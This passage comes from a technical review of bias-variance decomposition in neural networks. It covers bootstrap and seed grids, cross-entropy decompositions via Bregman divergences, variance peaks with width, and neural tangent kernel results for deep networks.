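Neal and colleagues used the bootstrap instead. A bootstrap training set contains as many examples as the original, drawn from it at random with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. They drew 50 such sets and, at every width, trained one network with a single hidden layer on each. With 50 networks, even the plain estimate of squared bias is too large by only 2% of the measured variance. They also computed 99% confidence intervals by resampling.

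The chance that $n$ draws all miss a given example is $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 0.37 for large $n$, so a bootstrap set contains about 63% of the original examples. For a dataset of 50,000 images, that is about 31,600 different images. Repeated examples add nothing new to fit, so bootstrapping also moves the interpolation threshold.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) argues that the examples missing from a bootstrap sample can make neural networks less accurate, so it trains every network on the full dataset. The missing examples may not fully explain the bootstrap's weak results. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found no benefit from bootstrap ensembles over simpler ones.

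Overlap causes a separate error, because any two bootstrap sets have about 40% of the original examples in common ($0.63^2$) and all of them share the sampling error of the one original sample. Consider a predictor that outputs the average of its $n$ training targets, each with mean $t$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Its true squared bias is zero and its true variance is $\sigma^2/n$. Predictions from bootstrap sets have almost exactly the right variance, but they centre on the average of the original sample, whose squared distance from $t$ is $\sigma^2/n$ on average. The bootstrap therefore gives a squared bias as large as the variance when the true value is zero, and drawing more bootstrap sets doesn't change this.

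Neural networks have no such simple formula, and the bootstrap variance may be wrong as well. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition*, tested the bootstrap variance on simulated classification tasks, where they could draw unlimited new training sets. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on each of 64 independent training sets of 300 examples, and mapped the variance across the input space. They then made the same map using bootstrap sets drawn from a single training set, and again using networks trained on one training set with different seeds. They concluded that both methods could serve as practical approximations. This is encouraging for estimating variance on small, low-dimensional problems, but the experiment did not test the bootstrap's estimate of squared bias.

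### Separating the sources with a grid

Separating initialisation variance from sampling variance requires several seeds for each of several training sets. Neal and colleagues trained 100 networks per width, using 10 seeds for each of 10 training sets. The spread over seeds within each training set gives the initialisation variance, and the spread between the training sets' averages gives the sampling variance.

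Sampling variance can be estimated by averaging predictions over ten seeds for each training set, then taking the variance of those averages across training sets. If each training set has its own ten seeds, this estimate is too large on average by a tenth of the initialisation variance, because the averages still contain some randomness from the seeds. With a true sampling variance of 0.01 and an initialisation variance of 0.03, the estimate averages 0.013. Subtracting a tenth of the estimated initialisation variance corrects this.

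*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same kind of grid, with equal numbers of bootstrap sets and seeds, to compare the two sources at each test point. It also trains a separate ensemble on the full dataset to check whether the spread among that ensemble's members reflects the variation due to seeds.

### The decomposition for cross-entropy

For a one-hot label, cross-entropy is $-\log\pi_c$, where $\pi_c$ is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class $c$. It splits cleanly into bias and variance, contrary to what Neal and colleagues wrote, but the split uses a different kind of average in place of the mean prediction.

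The result holds for any Bregman divergence, a measure of the difference between two vectors $a$ and $b$ built from a strictly convex function $G$:

$$D_G[a\,\|\,b]=G(a)-G(b)-\nabla G(b)\cdot(a-b).$$

This is the height of $G$ at $a$ above the tangent at $b$. It equals the squared distance when $G(a)=\lVert a\rVert^2$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of probabilities when $G(a)=\sum_k a_k\log a_k$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence equals cross-entropy when $a$ is a one-hot label.

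Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof that the expected loss is again a sum of noise, bias and variance. The mean prediction gives way to a central prediction, the point with the smallest average divergence to the networks' predictions. At this point, the gradient of $G$ equals the average of its gradients at the individual predictions. For squared error, the central prediction is the ordinary mean. For cross-entropy, the gradient is a logarithm plus a constant, so one averages the log-probabilities, takes exponentials, and rescales the results to add up to one. Calling the outcome $\bar\pi$, the expected cross-entropy for an observed label is

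$$\mathbb{E}[-\log\pi_c]=\underbrace{-\log\bar\pi_c}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi]}_{\text{variance}} .$$

As with squared error, using the observed label puts the label noise into the bias.

Suppose two equally likely networks give probabilities of $(0.9,0.1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$, and the first class is correct. Averaging the logarithms and taking exponentials gives $(0.671,0.224)$, which add up to 0.894. Rescaling gives $\bar\pi=(0.75,0.25)$, whereas the ordinary mean is $(0.70,0.30)$. The bias is $-\log 0.75=0.288$. The variance is minus the logarithm of the sum before rescaling, $-\log 0.894=0.112$. Before rounding, the bias and variance add up to 0.399, the average cross-entropy of the two networks.

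Gruber and Buettner show that the variance can also be computed directly from the logits, the raw outputs that a classifier converts into probabilities. If $z$ is the vector of logits and $\operatorname{LSE}(z)=\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, the variance is $\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{LSE}(z)]-\operatorname{LSE}(\mathbb{E}[z])$.

*Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (2022) shows that averaging an ensemble's log-probabilities always reduces variance and leaves bias unchanged, as ordinary averaging does under squared error. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proves that, among continuous losses that are zero only for a perfect prediction, only Bregman divergences have a clean decomposition, apart from changes of variable. The proof rules out a clean decomposition for absolute error, and Heskes concludes that the error rate has none either.

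The cross-entropy estimates are harder to correct. With a finite number of networks, the experimenter has to estimate the central prediction from the same networks whose spread around it is being measured. This estimate is by definition the point with the smallest average divergence to those networks, so the estimated variance is too small on average. The bias, calculated as the average loss minus the variance, is too large by the same amount. In the example above, two networks drawn at random are identical half the time, which gives an estimated variance of zero. On average, the variance estimate is 0.056 instead of 0.112, and the bias estimate is 0.343 instead of 0.288.

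For both squared error and cross-entropy, the variance estimated from a finite number of networks is too low on average. With squared error, the shortfall is always a fraction $1/E$ of the variance, where $E$ is the number of networks, so dividing by $E-1$ instead of $E$ corrects it. With cross-entropy, the shortfall depends on the whole distribution of predictions, and Yang and colleagues could not find an unbiased estimator. They trained 20 networks per width, using four random splits of the data into five disjoint sets of 10,000 images. Going from one split to four lowered the estimated bias and raised the estimated variance, but the shapes of the curves against width stayed the same.

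### How many networks a single test point needs

Return to squared error and assume that the predictions at one test point follow a normal distribution with variance $v$, that the true squared bias is $b^2$, and that the label is noise-free. The standard errors, which give the typical size of the random error in each estimate, are then

$$\operatorname{SE}(s^2)=v\sqrt{\frac{2}{E-1}},\qquad \operatorname{SE}\big(\widehat{\text{bias}^2}\big)=\sqrt{\frac{4b^2v}{E}+\frac{2v^2}{E(E-1)}} .$$

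For the earlier values of $b^2=0.01$ and $v=0.04$, they come to:

| Independent networks | Standard error of squared bias | Standard error of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

With two networks, the standard errors of both terms at a single test point are larger than the terms themselves. Averaging over thousands of test images cancels much of this error, which is why a few networks per width were enough for the averages that Yang and colleagues reported.

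The number of networks needed depends on the question. Telling which term is larger in this example takes about 25 networks. With that many, the true gap of 0.03 between the terms is about twice the standard error of its estimate. Estimating a term with a standard error of 10% takes about 200 networks for the variance and 1,600 for the squared bias. These counts assume independent training sets, and dividing CIFAR-10 into 25 disjoint sets would leave only 2,000 images in each. Estimates at single test points therefore require much smaller training sets or overlapping ones, unless the task is simulated and new data can be generated as needed.

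## Why does variance rise and then fall as networks get wider?

In most experiments that vary a network's width, squared bias falls steadily, while variance rises to a peak and then falls. The fall is mostly in initialisation variance, because very wide networks trained on the same data from different starting weights make similar predictions. Simple linear models reproduce parts of this pattern, but the proofs rely on assumptions that trained networks don't meet.

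### The first modern measurements, 2018

Neal and colleagues varied the width of networks with one hidden layer. They trained the networks on three full image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They also trained on two small datasets, one of 100 MNIST images and one of 80 noisy points from a sine curve. They used no weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or other explicit regularisation. On MNIST, they kept training long after the networks classified every training image correctly.

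Squared bias and variance both fell with width on all five tasks. In the sine curve task, 100 networks were trained at each of 12 widths, from 5 to 10,000 units. Plots of the functions they learned show the curves becoming more alike as width grew. The widest networks had about 30,000 parameters to fit 80 points, so under the classical argument their curves should have been erratic and very different from one network to the next.

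Splitting the variance into initialisation variance and sampling variance showed that the fall came from initialisation variance, which was substantial in narrow networks and fell with width once the networks were over-parameterised. Sampling variance rose slowly and then levelled off, so it made up most of the variance in wide networks. The random-features model behaves similarly as features are added.

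The result on 100 images was the same with gradient descent on the whole training set at once, which removes the randomness from the order of the examples, and with LBFGS, an optimiser that uses the curvature of the loss. But it did depend on the step size, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Neal and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each width. When they instead used 0.01 for every width, the variance curve was U-shaped and squared bias no longer fell steadily. They argue that a single step size suits some widths better than others. This is reasonable, but the trend on very small datasets therefore depends on the training settings as well as on width. The experiments on the three full datasets don't have this problem, because each used one step size for all widths.

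### A rise before the fall, 2020

Yang and colleagues varied the width of ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 by changing the number of filters, small pattern detectors that the network applies across the whole image. The first group of layers had between 2 and 64 filters, compared with 16 in the standard network, and the later groups had two, four and eight times as many as the first. As width increased, squared bias fell steadily, while variance rose and then fell. Variance was small compared with squared bias, so test error fell with each increase in width.

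The same pattern appeared in two other image classifiers, ResNeXt29 and VGG11, and in ResNet34 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. It also appeared in networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Several of these checks used only one random split of the data, so their estimates are noisier than those of the main experiment. The range of architectures is good evidence that the pattern is common in image classification, but the experiments did not cover other kinds of task.

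The studies by Neal and colleagues and Yang and colleagues differ less than they appear to. Neal and colleagues emphasised only the fall in variance, but Yang and colleagues point out that some of the 2018 plots show a rise first. Geman and colleagues reported rising variance in 1992, which could be the left side of the same curve, since most of their networks were very small.

### Three shapes of error curve

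Test error rises with width only where variance increases by more than squared bias falls. The shape of the error curve therefore depends on how large the variance is relative to squared bias. The invented figures below keep squared bias the same and multiply variance by 5 or 20.

| Width | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error with 5 times the variance | Error with 20 times the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
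| 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

With the original variance, the error falls steadily. With five times the variance, the error falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent. With 20 times the variance, the error rises to a single peak and then falls.

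Yang and colleagues observed all three shapes. Error fell steadily in most of their experiments, and double descent appeared when they added label noise. The single peak appeared when they trained ResNet34 with cross-entropy loss on 10,000 images and used the bias-variance decomposition for that loss.

The table also shows why test error alone isn't enough to tell whether there is a trade-off. Between widths 1 and 4, variance grows sixfold, but the error in the first error column falls by more than half.

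### Why label noise brings out double descent

In the label-noise experiment, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet34 on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They gave each training label a 10% or 20% chance of being replaced with a random class. The noise increased the variance, and test error showed double descent instead of falling steadily.

A short calculation shows why the noise affects mainly the variance. At the 20% setting, a training label is correct with probability 0.82, because the random replacement is sometimes the right class. Each of the nine wrong classes has probability 0.02. The variance of the one-hot training label is then

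$$1-0.82^2-9\times0.02^2=0.324 .$$

A network that learned these probabilities exactly would predict 0.82 for the correct class and 0.02 for each of the others. The squared distance between this prediction and the clean label would be $0.18^2+9\times0.02^2=0.036$, which counts as squared bias. The random variation in the labels is therefore nine times as large as the systematic shift.

How much this variation affects the predictions depends on width. A narrow network can't fit individual wrong labels, so it partly averages them out. In the random-features model, the effect of label noise is largest near the interpolation threshold and smaller in wider models. Label noise therefore raises variance most at intermediate widths, and it can make error rise and fall again there when it would otherwise fall steadily with width.

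When Yang and colleagues compared two strengths of weight decay on clean labels, the stronger one gave lower variance. A ridge penalty also lowers variance near the peak in the random-features model.

### A linear network with unlimited data

Yang and colleagues also analysed the random-features model with no nonlinearity. This makes it a linear network, and its variance peak has a simple formula. The network is

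$$f(x)=\beta\cdot(Wx),$$

where $W$ is the fixed random first layer, with $p$ rows and $d$ columns, and $\beta$ holds the trained weights. The target is $\theta\cdot x$, a linear function with no label noise, and its scale is chosen so that its average square over test inputs is 1. The inputs spread equally in all directions. In the simplest case, the amount of data is unlimited and the ridge penalty is close to zero.

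The first step is to find the trained network. Its prediction can also be written as $(W^\top\beta)\cdot x$, so its coefficient vector must lie in the subspace spanned by the $p$ rows of $W$. With unlimited data, training finds the vector in that subspace closest to $\theta$. This is $P\theta$, where $P$ is the projection onto the subspace, and so

$$f(x)=(P\theta)\cdot x .$$

For $p\le d$, let $g=p/d$ be the fraction of the input dimensions that the subspace contains. A random projection keeps, on average, a fraction $g$ of a vector's squared length. The lost part causes the error, so the expected error is $1-g$.

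The mean prediction requires the average of $P$ over all draws of $W$. No direction is special, so this average must be a multiple of the identity matrix. The diagonal entries of $P$ always add up to $p$, so the multiple is $p/d=g$. The mean prediction is therefore $g\,\theta\cdot x$, which gives

$$\text{squared bias}=(1-g)^2,\qquad \text{variance}=(1-g)-(1-g)^2=g(1-g).$$

| $g$ | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
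|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

Variance is largest when $g$ is exactly one half. Bias is larger than variance below that point and smaller above it. Very narrow networks make similar predictions because they all miss most of the target, and networks with $g$ close to 1 do so because they each capture nearly all of it. In between, different random subspaces capture different parts of the target, so the predictions vary more.

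A small ridge penalty moves the peak to slightly narrower networks. The peak is at approximately $g=\tfrac12-\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ is the penalty after scaling for the amount of data, so $\lambda_0=0.05$ moves it to about 0.45.

The data are unlimited, so sampling variance is zero and all of this variance comes from the random first layer. Averaging the predictions of many networks with different first layers would therefore remove it, reducing the error at $g=0.75$ from 0.25 to 0.0625.

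This case has more data than parameters at every width, so it does not explain networks that interpolate. Its variance peaks when $p$ is half the input dimension $d$, whereas the location of the peak at the interpolation threshold depends on the number of training examples. Once $p$ reaches $d$, the network fits its data exactly, but only because the target is linear and free of noise.

Yang and colleagues also plotted the same model with limited data, from 0.15 to 1.5 training examples per input dimension. Squared bias still fell steadily and variance still had a single peak. They conjecture that regularisation reduces variance in wide networks. But an explicit penalty can't be necessary, because variance also fell in the 2018 experiments without weight decay. If the conjecture is right for those networks, the regularisation must come from gradient descent.

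### Linear regression with more parameters than examples

Neal and colleagues begin their theory with a linear regression model that can interpolate its training data. The model has $N$ parameters and is trained on $n$ examples by gradient descent, starting from random weights $\theta_0$ with variance $1/N$. The training inputs are fixed, so only the starting weights and the label noise vary.

Each gradient step adds a combination of training inputs to the parameters. If $N>n$, some directions are perpendicular to every training input, and the parameters keep their starting values in those directions. Let $P_\perp$ be the projection onto these untouched directions, $X$ the matrix of training inputs, and $\Sigma^+$ the pseudoinverse of $X^\top X$, which inverts it only in directions that the data cover. The variance at a test input $x$ is

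$$\operatorname{Var}(f(x))=\underbrace{\frac{\lVert P_\perp x\rVert^2}{N}}_{\text{starting weights}}+\underbrace{\sigma^2\,x^\top\Sigma^+x}_{\text{label noise}} .$$

Neal and colleagues then average this over the training inputs. The first term disappears because training inputs have no component in the untouched directions. If the inputs are linearly independent, the second term averages $\sigma^2N/n$ up to $N=n$ and $\sigma^2$ beyond that. With 100 examples and $\sigma^2=0.1$, the variance is 0.05 with 50 parameters and 0.1 with 100 or more. They conclude that variance stops growing with the number of parameters once the model is over-parameterised.

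That conclusion is limited because the average is over training inputs, where any exact fit has a variance of $\sigma^2$. At new inputs, the label-noise variance depends on the number of parameters. If all inputs are independent random numbers, the earlier formulas for linear regression give a label-noise variance of 10 with 101 parameters, 0.1 with 200 and 0.011 with 1,000. The average over training inputs therefore does not show the peak at the interpolation threshold or the fall beyond it.

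Whether extra parameters remove the starting-weight term from the variance depends on how the inputs are scaled. Suppose every component of a new input has variance 1, so that its squared length is about $N$. The term is then $1-n/N$ on average, which rises from 0.5 at $N=2n$ to 0.9 at $N=10n$. If the inputs are rescaled to length 1, the term is $(1-n/N)/N$, which approaches zero as $N$ grows.

### The theorem on initialisation variance

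Neal and colleagues extend this argument to nonlinear networks by dividing the parameters into two parts. One part matters for the task and lies in a subspace whose dimension is small compared with $N$. The other part is irrelevant to training. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

1. Training neither changes the irrelevant part nor depends on it.
2. The relevant part reaches the same final value from all starting weights.
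3. The prediction changes by at most $L$ times the distance that the irrelevant part moves.
4. All starting weights are independent and normally distributed with variance $1/N$.

For a fixed training set, the variance over starting weights is then bounded by

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\theta_0}(f(x))\le \frac{2CL^2}{N},$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the network.

Only the irrelevant part still varies after training, so the proof can treat the prediction as a function of many independent normal variables, each with variance $1/N$. If such a function changes at a rate of at most $L$, its variance is at most a constant times $L^2/N$. If $L$ stays the same as the network grows from 10,000 to a million parameters, this bound falls by a factor of 100. The bound approaches zero whenever $L$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt N$.

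The linear model shows why that last condition matters. In this model, $L=\lVert P_\perp x\rVert$. For inputs with components of variance 1, $L^2/N$ is about $1-n/N$, so the bound doesn't shrink to zero as $N$ grows, and neither does the variance. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't imply that the variance falls.

The second assumption is the hardest to justify for real networks. It holds in linear regression because the best solution is unique in the directions the data cover. In a nonlinear network, different starting weights can lead to different solutions. Even swapping two hidden units changes the parameters without changing the function. The assumption also removes the variance that arises when training runs reach different solutions, which is much of what the theorem is meant to explain.

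Neal and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. They cite supporting experiments in which training moved the parameters mainly in a few directions. This is some evidence for the first assumption, but those directions may differ between training runs, and the runs may end at different points.

The fourth assumption doesn't match common practice either. Weights usually start with a variance of $2/n_{\text{in}}$. In the first layer, $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the network, which stays the same as the hidden layer gets wider. The theorem's $1/N$ would make these weights smaller in wider networks.

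Under the same assumptions, sampling variance depends on network size only through the dimension of the relevant subspace. If that dimension levelled off, sampling variance would too, as it did in the 2018 measurements. The theory is consistent with those results but doesn't show that they had this cause.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) found an exception to the steady fall in squared bias. Their study, the closest recent counterpart to the earlier width experiments, examined networks that generate images by removing noise in small steps. They trained U-Nets, a type of image network, on small greyscale photographs of faces and varied the width from about 29,000 to 240 million parameters. They estimated squared bias and variance by training ten networks on separate sets of images.

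Variance rose to a peak and then fell, as in image classifiers. Squared bias fell at first, but it began to rise again before the variance peak and levelled off at a high value in the widest networks. The training task caused this rise, because each photograph appears several times with different noise. A very wide network can fit this task best by restoring the specific photographs it trained on, which produces systematic errors on new images. When Urfin and colleagues stopped training at the point of lowest test error, test error fell steadily with width. The rise in bias therefore depends on training time as well as width.

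Recent studies of transformers, the networks used in language models, usually compare models that grow in width and depth together. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared models trained with five random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions for the next token (a word or part of a word). Late in training, the larger models became more alike across seeds, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. This is consistent with initialisation variance falling as models grow, but the study did not measure bias.

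Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimated bias and variance for cross-entropy. They measured variance as the reduction in loss from averaging log-probabilities over seeds. They measured bias, the error that all the seeds share, as the remaining loss minus an estimate of the unavoidable part. Both fell approximately as powers of the number of parameters. For four families of models that differ only in their seeds, the fitted powers imply the following reductions for every tenfold increase in parameters.

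| Model family | Fall in variance | Fall in shared error |
|---|---|---|
| DataDecide, trained on C4 web text | 31% | 42% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 30% | 45% |
| Delphi | 37% | 53% |
| Character-level models | 17% | 32% |

Shared error falls faster than variance, so variance makes up a growing share of the error that a better model could remove. The size of this trend depends on an uncertain estimate of the unavoidable loss. Shared error also includes variance from the choice of training set, because the average is taken only over seeds.

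The fitted variance curves fall over the whole range of model sizes. If transformers have a variance peak like that of image classifiers, it may lie at smaller sizes. The character-level models had at least 25 bytes of training text per parameter, far too much to fit exactly, so variance can fall without interpolation.

Variance makes up a growing share of the error, but ensembles are not yet a better use of parameters than single models. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared pairs and triples of models with single models that had the same total number of parameters, most of the ensembles had a higher loss, although the gap generally narrowed with size.

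Two other recent studies measure a different kind of spread, so their results are not directly comparable. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured spread across model sizes mostly with dropout, which randomly switches off units in a trained network. This spread fell as vision transformers got larger. In ResNets of 18 to 152 layers, the spread from dropout did not clearly fall with size, and the spread from a method that learns a distribution over the weights rose.

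In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of different sizes to imitate an optimisation algorithm. Squared bias fell much faster than variance as the models grew. However, they averaged over repeated runs of one trained model, so any error caused by its particular starting weights or training set counted as squared bias.

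## What does theory say about depth in very wide networks?

If every hidden layer is infinitely wide, the prediction after gradient descent has an exact formula, which gives the squared bias and variance at a test point for any depth. In this limit, a very deep ReLU network (one whose units apply $\max(0,z)$) makes almost the same prediction at every new input, so with balanced labels most of its error is squared bias rather than variance. Networks of ordinary width can avoid this because their features change during training.

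Most of these calculations hold the training set fixed, so variance here means the spread over starting weights alone.

### Two kernels

Before training, the output $f_0(x)$ is a sum of small random contributions from the units of the last hidden layer. With very many units, the sum follows a normal distribution with mean zero. The first kernel is the covariance of the starting outputs at two inputs:

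$$K(x,x')=\mathbb{E}[f_0(x)\,f_0(x')].$$

When $K(x,x')$ is large, networks that start with a high output at $x$ tend to start with a high output at $x'$ too.

The second kernel describes training. When gradient descent adjusts the parameters to change the output at a training input $x'$, the output at $x$ moves as well, in proportion to

$$\Theta(x,x')=\sum_p\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

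In a narrow network, the neural tangent kernel $\Theta$ depends on the starting weights and changes during training. As the layers widen, it approaches a function that is the same for every draw of the starting weights and stays constant throughout training. Each weight barely moves, but there are so many weights that the output still changes as much as training requires. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tested whether the kernel stays constant in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, using ReLU networks with three hidden layers trained on 128 MNIST images. The relative change in $\Theta$ over training fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width.

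In *Lecture notes*, Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) class both kernels as descriptions of lazy training. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) points out that changing the scale of the output can also produce lazy training, in a network of any width.

### The mean and variance of the trained prediction

Let $X$ be the training inputs and $Y$ their targets. With very small steps of size $\eta$, the outputs at the training inputs change at the rate

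$$\frac{df(X)}{dt}=\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\,\big(Y-f(X)\big).$$

Because $\Theta$ is constant, the errors shrink exponentially until the network fits every training target. The output at a test input $x$ moves along with them and ends at

$$f(x)=f_0(x)+a\cdot\big(Y-f_0(X)\big),\qquad a=\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x).$$

Each entry of $a$ is the amount by which the test prediction rises when the corresponding training target rises by one. The only random quantity left is the starting output, which has mean zero. The mean prediction is therefore $m(x)=a\cdot Y$, and the variance is

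$$\operatorname{Var}(f(x))=K(x,x)-2\,a\cdot K(X,x)+a\cdot K(X,X)\,a .$$

$K(x,x)$ is the variance of the output at $x$ before training. The middle term usually reduces it, because a network that starts too high at $x$ often also starts too high at similar training inputs, and training corrects both. The last term adds back some variance, because the corrections depend on the random starting outputs. The three terms add up to the variance of $f_0(x)-a\cdot f_0(X)$, the part of the starting output that the training data leave uncorrected. This variance is zero at a training input and close to $K(x,x)$ at a test input that has little in common with the training inputs.

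In this limit, the variance over starting weights doesn't depend on the targets $Y$, though changing the labels of a fixed training set can change the squared bias at a test point.

In the formula, a network's final prediction depends on its initial output, so some variance from the random initial weights can survive at infinite width. If every network started with an output of zero everywhere, all of them would end with the same prediction. The random-features model effectively starts from zero, so it loses all variance from its weights as features are added, while an ordinary infinitely wide network keeps some.

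When only the last layer trains, $\Theta$ equals $K$, and the variance becomes $K(x,x)-K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x)$. This equals the variance that Bayesian inference would assign to the prediction. Lee and colleagues show that the two generally differ when all layers train, so the spread of a fully trained ensemble is not a Bayesian measure of confidence, even at infinite width.

### One training point and one test point

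Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, work through the smallest possible case. The training point has input $x_+$ and target $y_+$, and the test point has input $x_-$ and target $y_-$. The vector $a$ is then a single ratio, $c=\Theta(x_-,x_+)/\Theta(x_+,x_+)$, and the mean prediction is $c\,y_+$. Writing $K_{-+}$ for $K(x_-,x_+)$, and so on,

$$\text{squared bias}=(c\,y_+-y_-)^2,\qquad \text{variance}=K_{--}-2c\,K_{-+}+c^2K_{++}.$$

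For ReLU networks, suppose that both inputs have the same length and that the weights start with the usual variance of $2/n_{\text{in}}$. The starting output then has the same variance, $K_0$, at every depth. Roberts and Yaida also set the learning rates so that no layer dominates $\Theta$. As depth grows, the starting outputs at any two inputs become nearly identical, so $K_{-+}$ approaches $K_0$. The ratio changes from layer $\ell$ to the next approximately as

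$$c_{\ell+1}=\Big(1-\frac{4}{\ell}\Big)c_\ell+\frac{1}{\ell}.$$

The new layer adds $1/\ell$ to $c$ and removes a fraction $4/\ell$ of it. Of that fraction, $3/\ell$ comes from units that are active for one input and inactive for the other, and $1/\ell$ comes from the growth of the denominator $\Theta(x_+,x_+)$. The gain and loss balance when $4c=1$, so $c$ tends to $1/4$.

Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, provide an independent check. For $n$ training points, they find that the largest eigenvalue of a deep ReLU network's $\Theta$ is $(n+3)/3$ times the others. For a kernel in which every pair of inputs has ratio $c$, the largest eigenvalue is $1+nc/(1-c)$ times the others, which equals $(n+3)/3$ when $c=1/4$.

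With $c=1/4$, the variance is $(1-\tfrac14)^2K_0=\tfrac{9}{16}K_0$. If both targets are 1, the squared bias is $(\tfrac14-1)^2=\tfrac{9}{16}$, which is larger than the variance when $K_0$ is below 1. The book defines squared-error loss with a factor of $\tfrac12$, so its expected test loss is half the sum of the two terms, $\tfrac{9}{32}(1+K_0)$.

This tie at $K_0=1$ depends on the targets. The next table keeps the training target at 1 and changes the test target.

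| Test target | Squared bias | Bias dominates if $K_0$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5625 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | Never |
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.11 |
| −1 | 1.5625 | 2.78 |

When the targets are equal, the value $1/4$ does not affect the comparison, because both terms contain the factor $(1-c)^2$. This factor multiplies the squared target in the bias term and $K_0$, the variance of the starting output, in the variance term. Bias therefore dominates whenever the squared target is larger than $K_0$. A network whose last layer starts with small weights easily meets this condition at any depth.

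### How quickly the deep limit arrives

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, set out a closed-form recursion for ReLU networks without added constants, which makes it possible to follow $c$ layer by layer. Let $\rho_\ell$ be the correlation between the starting outputs at the two inputs in a network of depth $\ell$. Rescaled so that $K_0$ stays at 1, the recursion is

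$$s_\ell=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho_\ell}{\pi},\qquad \rho_{\ell+1}=\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho_\ell^2}}{\pi}+s_\ell\,\rho_\ell,\qquad T_{\ell+1}=s_\ell T_\ell+\rho_{\ell+1},$$

with $T_1=\rho_1$ and $c_\ell=T_\ell/\ell$. The results below are for two inputs at right angles ($\rho_1=0$) and two targets of 1. Depth counts layers of weights, so a network of depth 1 has no hidden layer.

| Depth | Correlation $\rho$ | Ratio $c$ | Squared bias | Variance |
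|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The first few hidden layers reduce both squared bias and variance. The ratio $c$ rises above its limit, peaks at about 0.32 near depth 12, and then slowly falls back toward it, so squared bias rises again in very deep networks. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a well-scaled network's kernel, divided by depth, approaches its limit at the rate $\log(L)/L$, where $L$ is the depth. This is slow enough that a 100-layer network differs noticeably from an infinitely deep one.

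### Tanh, other smooth activations and linear networks

For smooth activations, Roberts and Yaida calculate the two terms only for inputs a small distance $\delta$ apart. Some activations, such as tanh, are odd, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. For odd activations with well-scaled weights, $1-c$ is proportional to $\delta^2$ and doesn't depend on depth. Variance is proportional to $\delta^2/L$, because the starting output gets smaller with depth in this set-up. If the two targets are equal, squared bias is proportional to $\delta^4$. Variance is then larger than squared bias when the inputs are close together and the network is shallow, but smaller once the depth exceeds order $1/\delta^2$.

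Xiao and colleagues study tanh-like networks in which the variance of the starting output stays at a fixed positive value. In their setting, $c$ tends to $1/3$, and starting outputs again become identical across inputs. With both targets equal to 1, squared bias is $4/9$ and variance is $4/9$ of the starting variance, so bias dominates under the same condition as for ReLU.

Squared bias can grow with depth for smooth activations that belong to the same family as tanh but are not odd. Roberts and Yaida find that the gap $1-c$ then grows as $L^{1-p}$, where $p$ depends on the activation and is below 1. With $p=0.5$, for example, making a network four times as deep doubles the gap and, for equal targets, quadruples the squared bias, as long as the inputs remain close. GELU and Swish, two smooth activations common in practice, belong to a different family.

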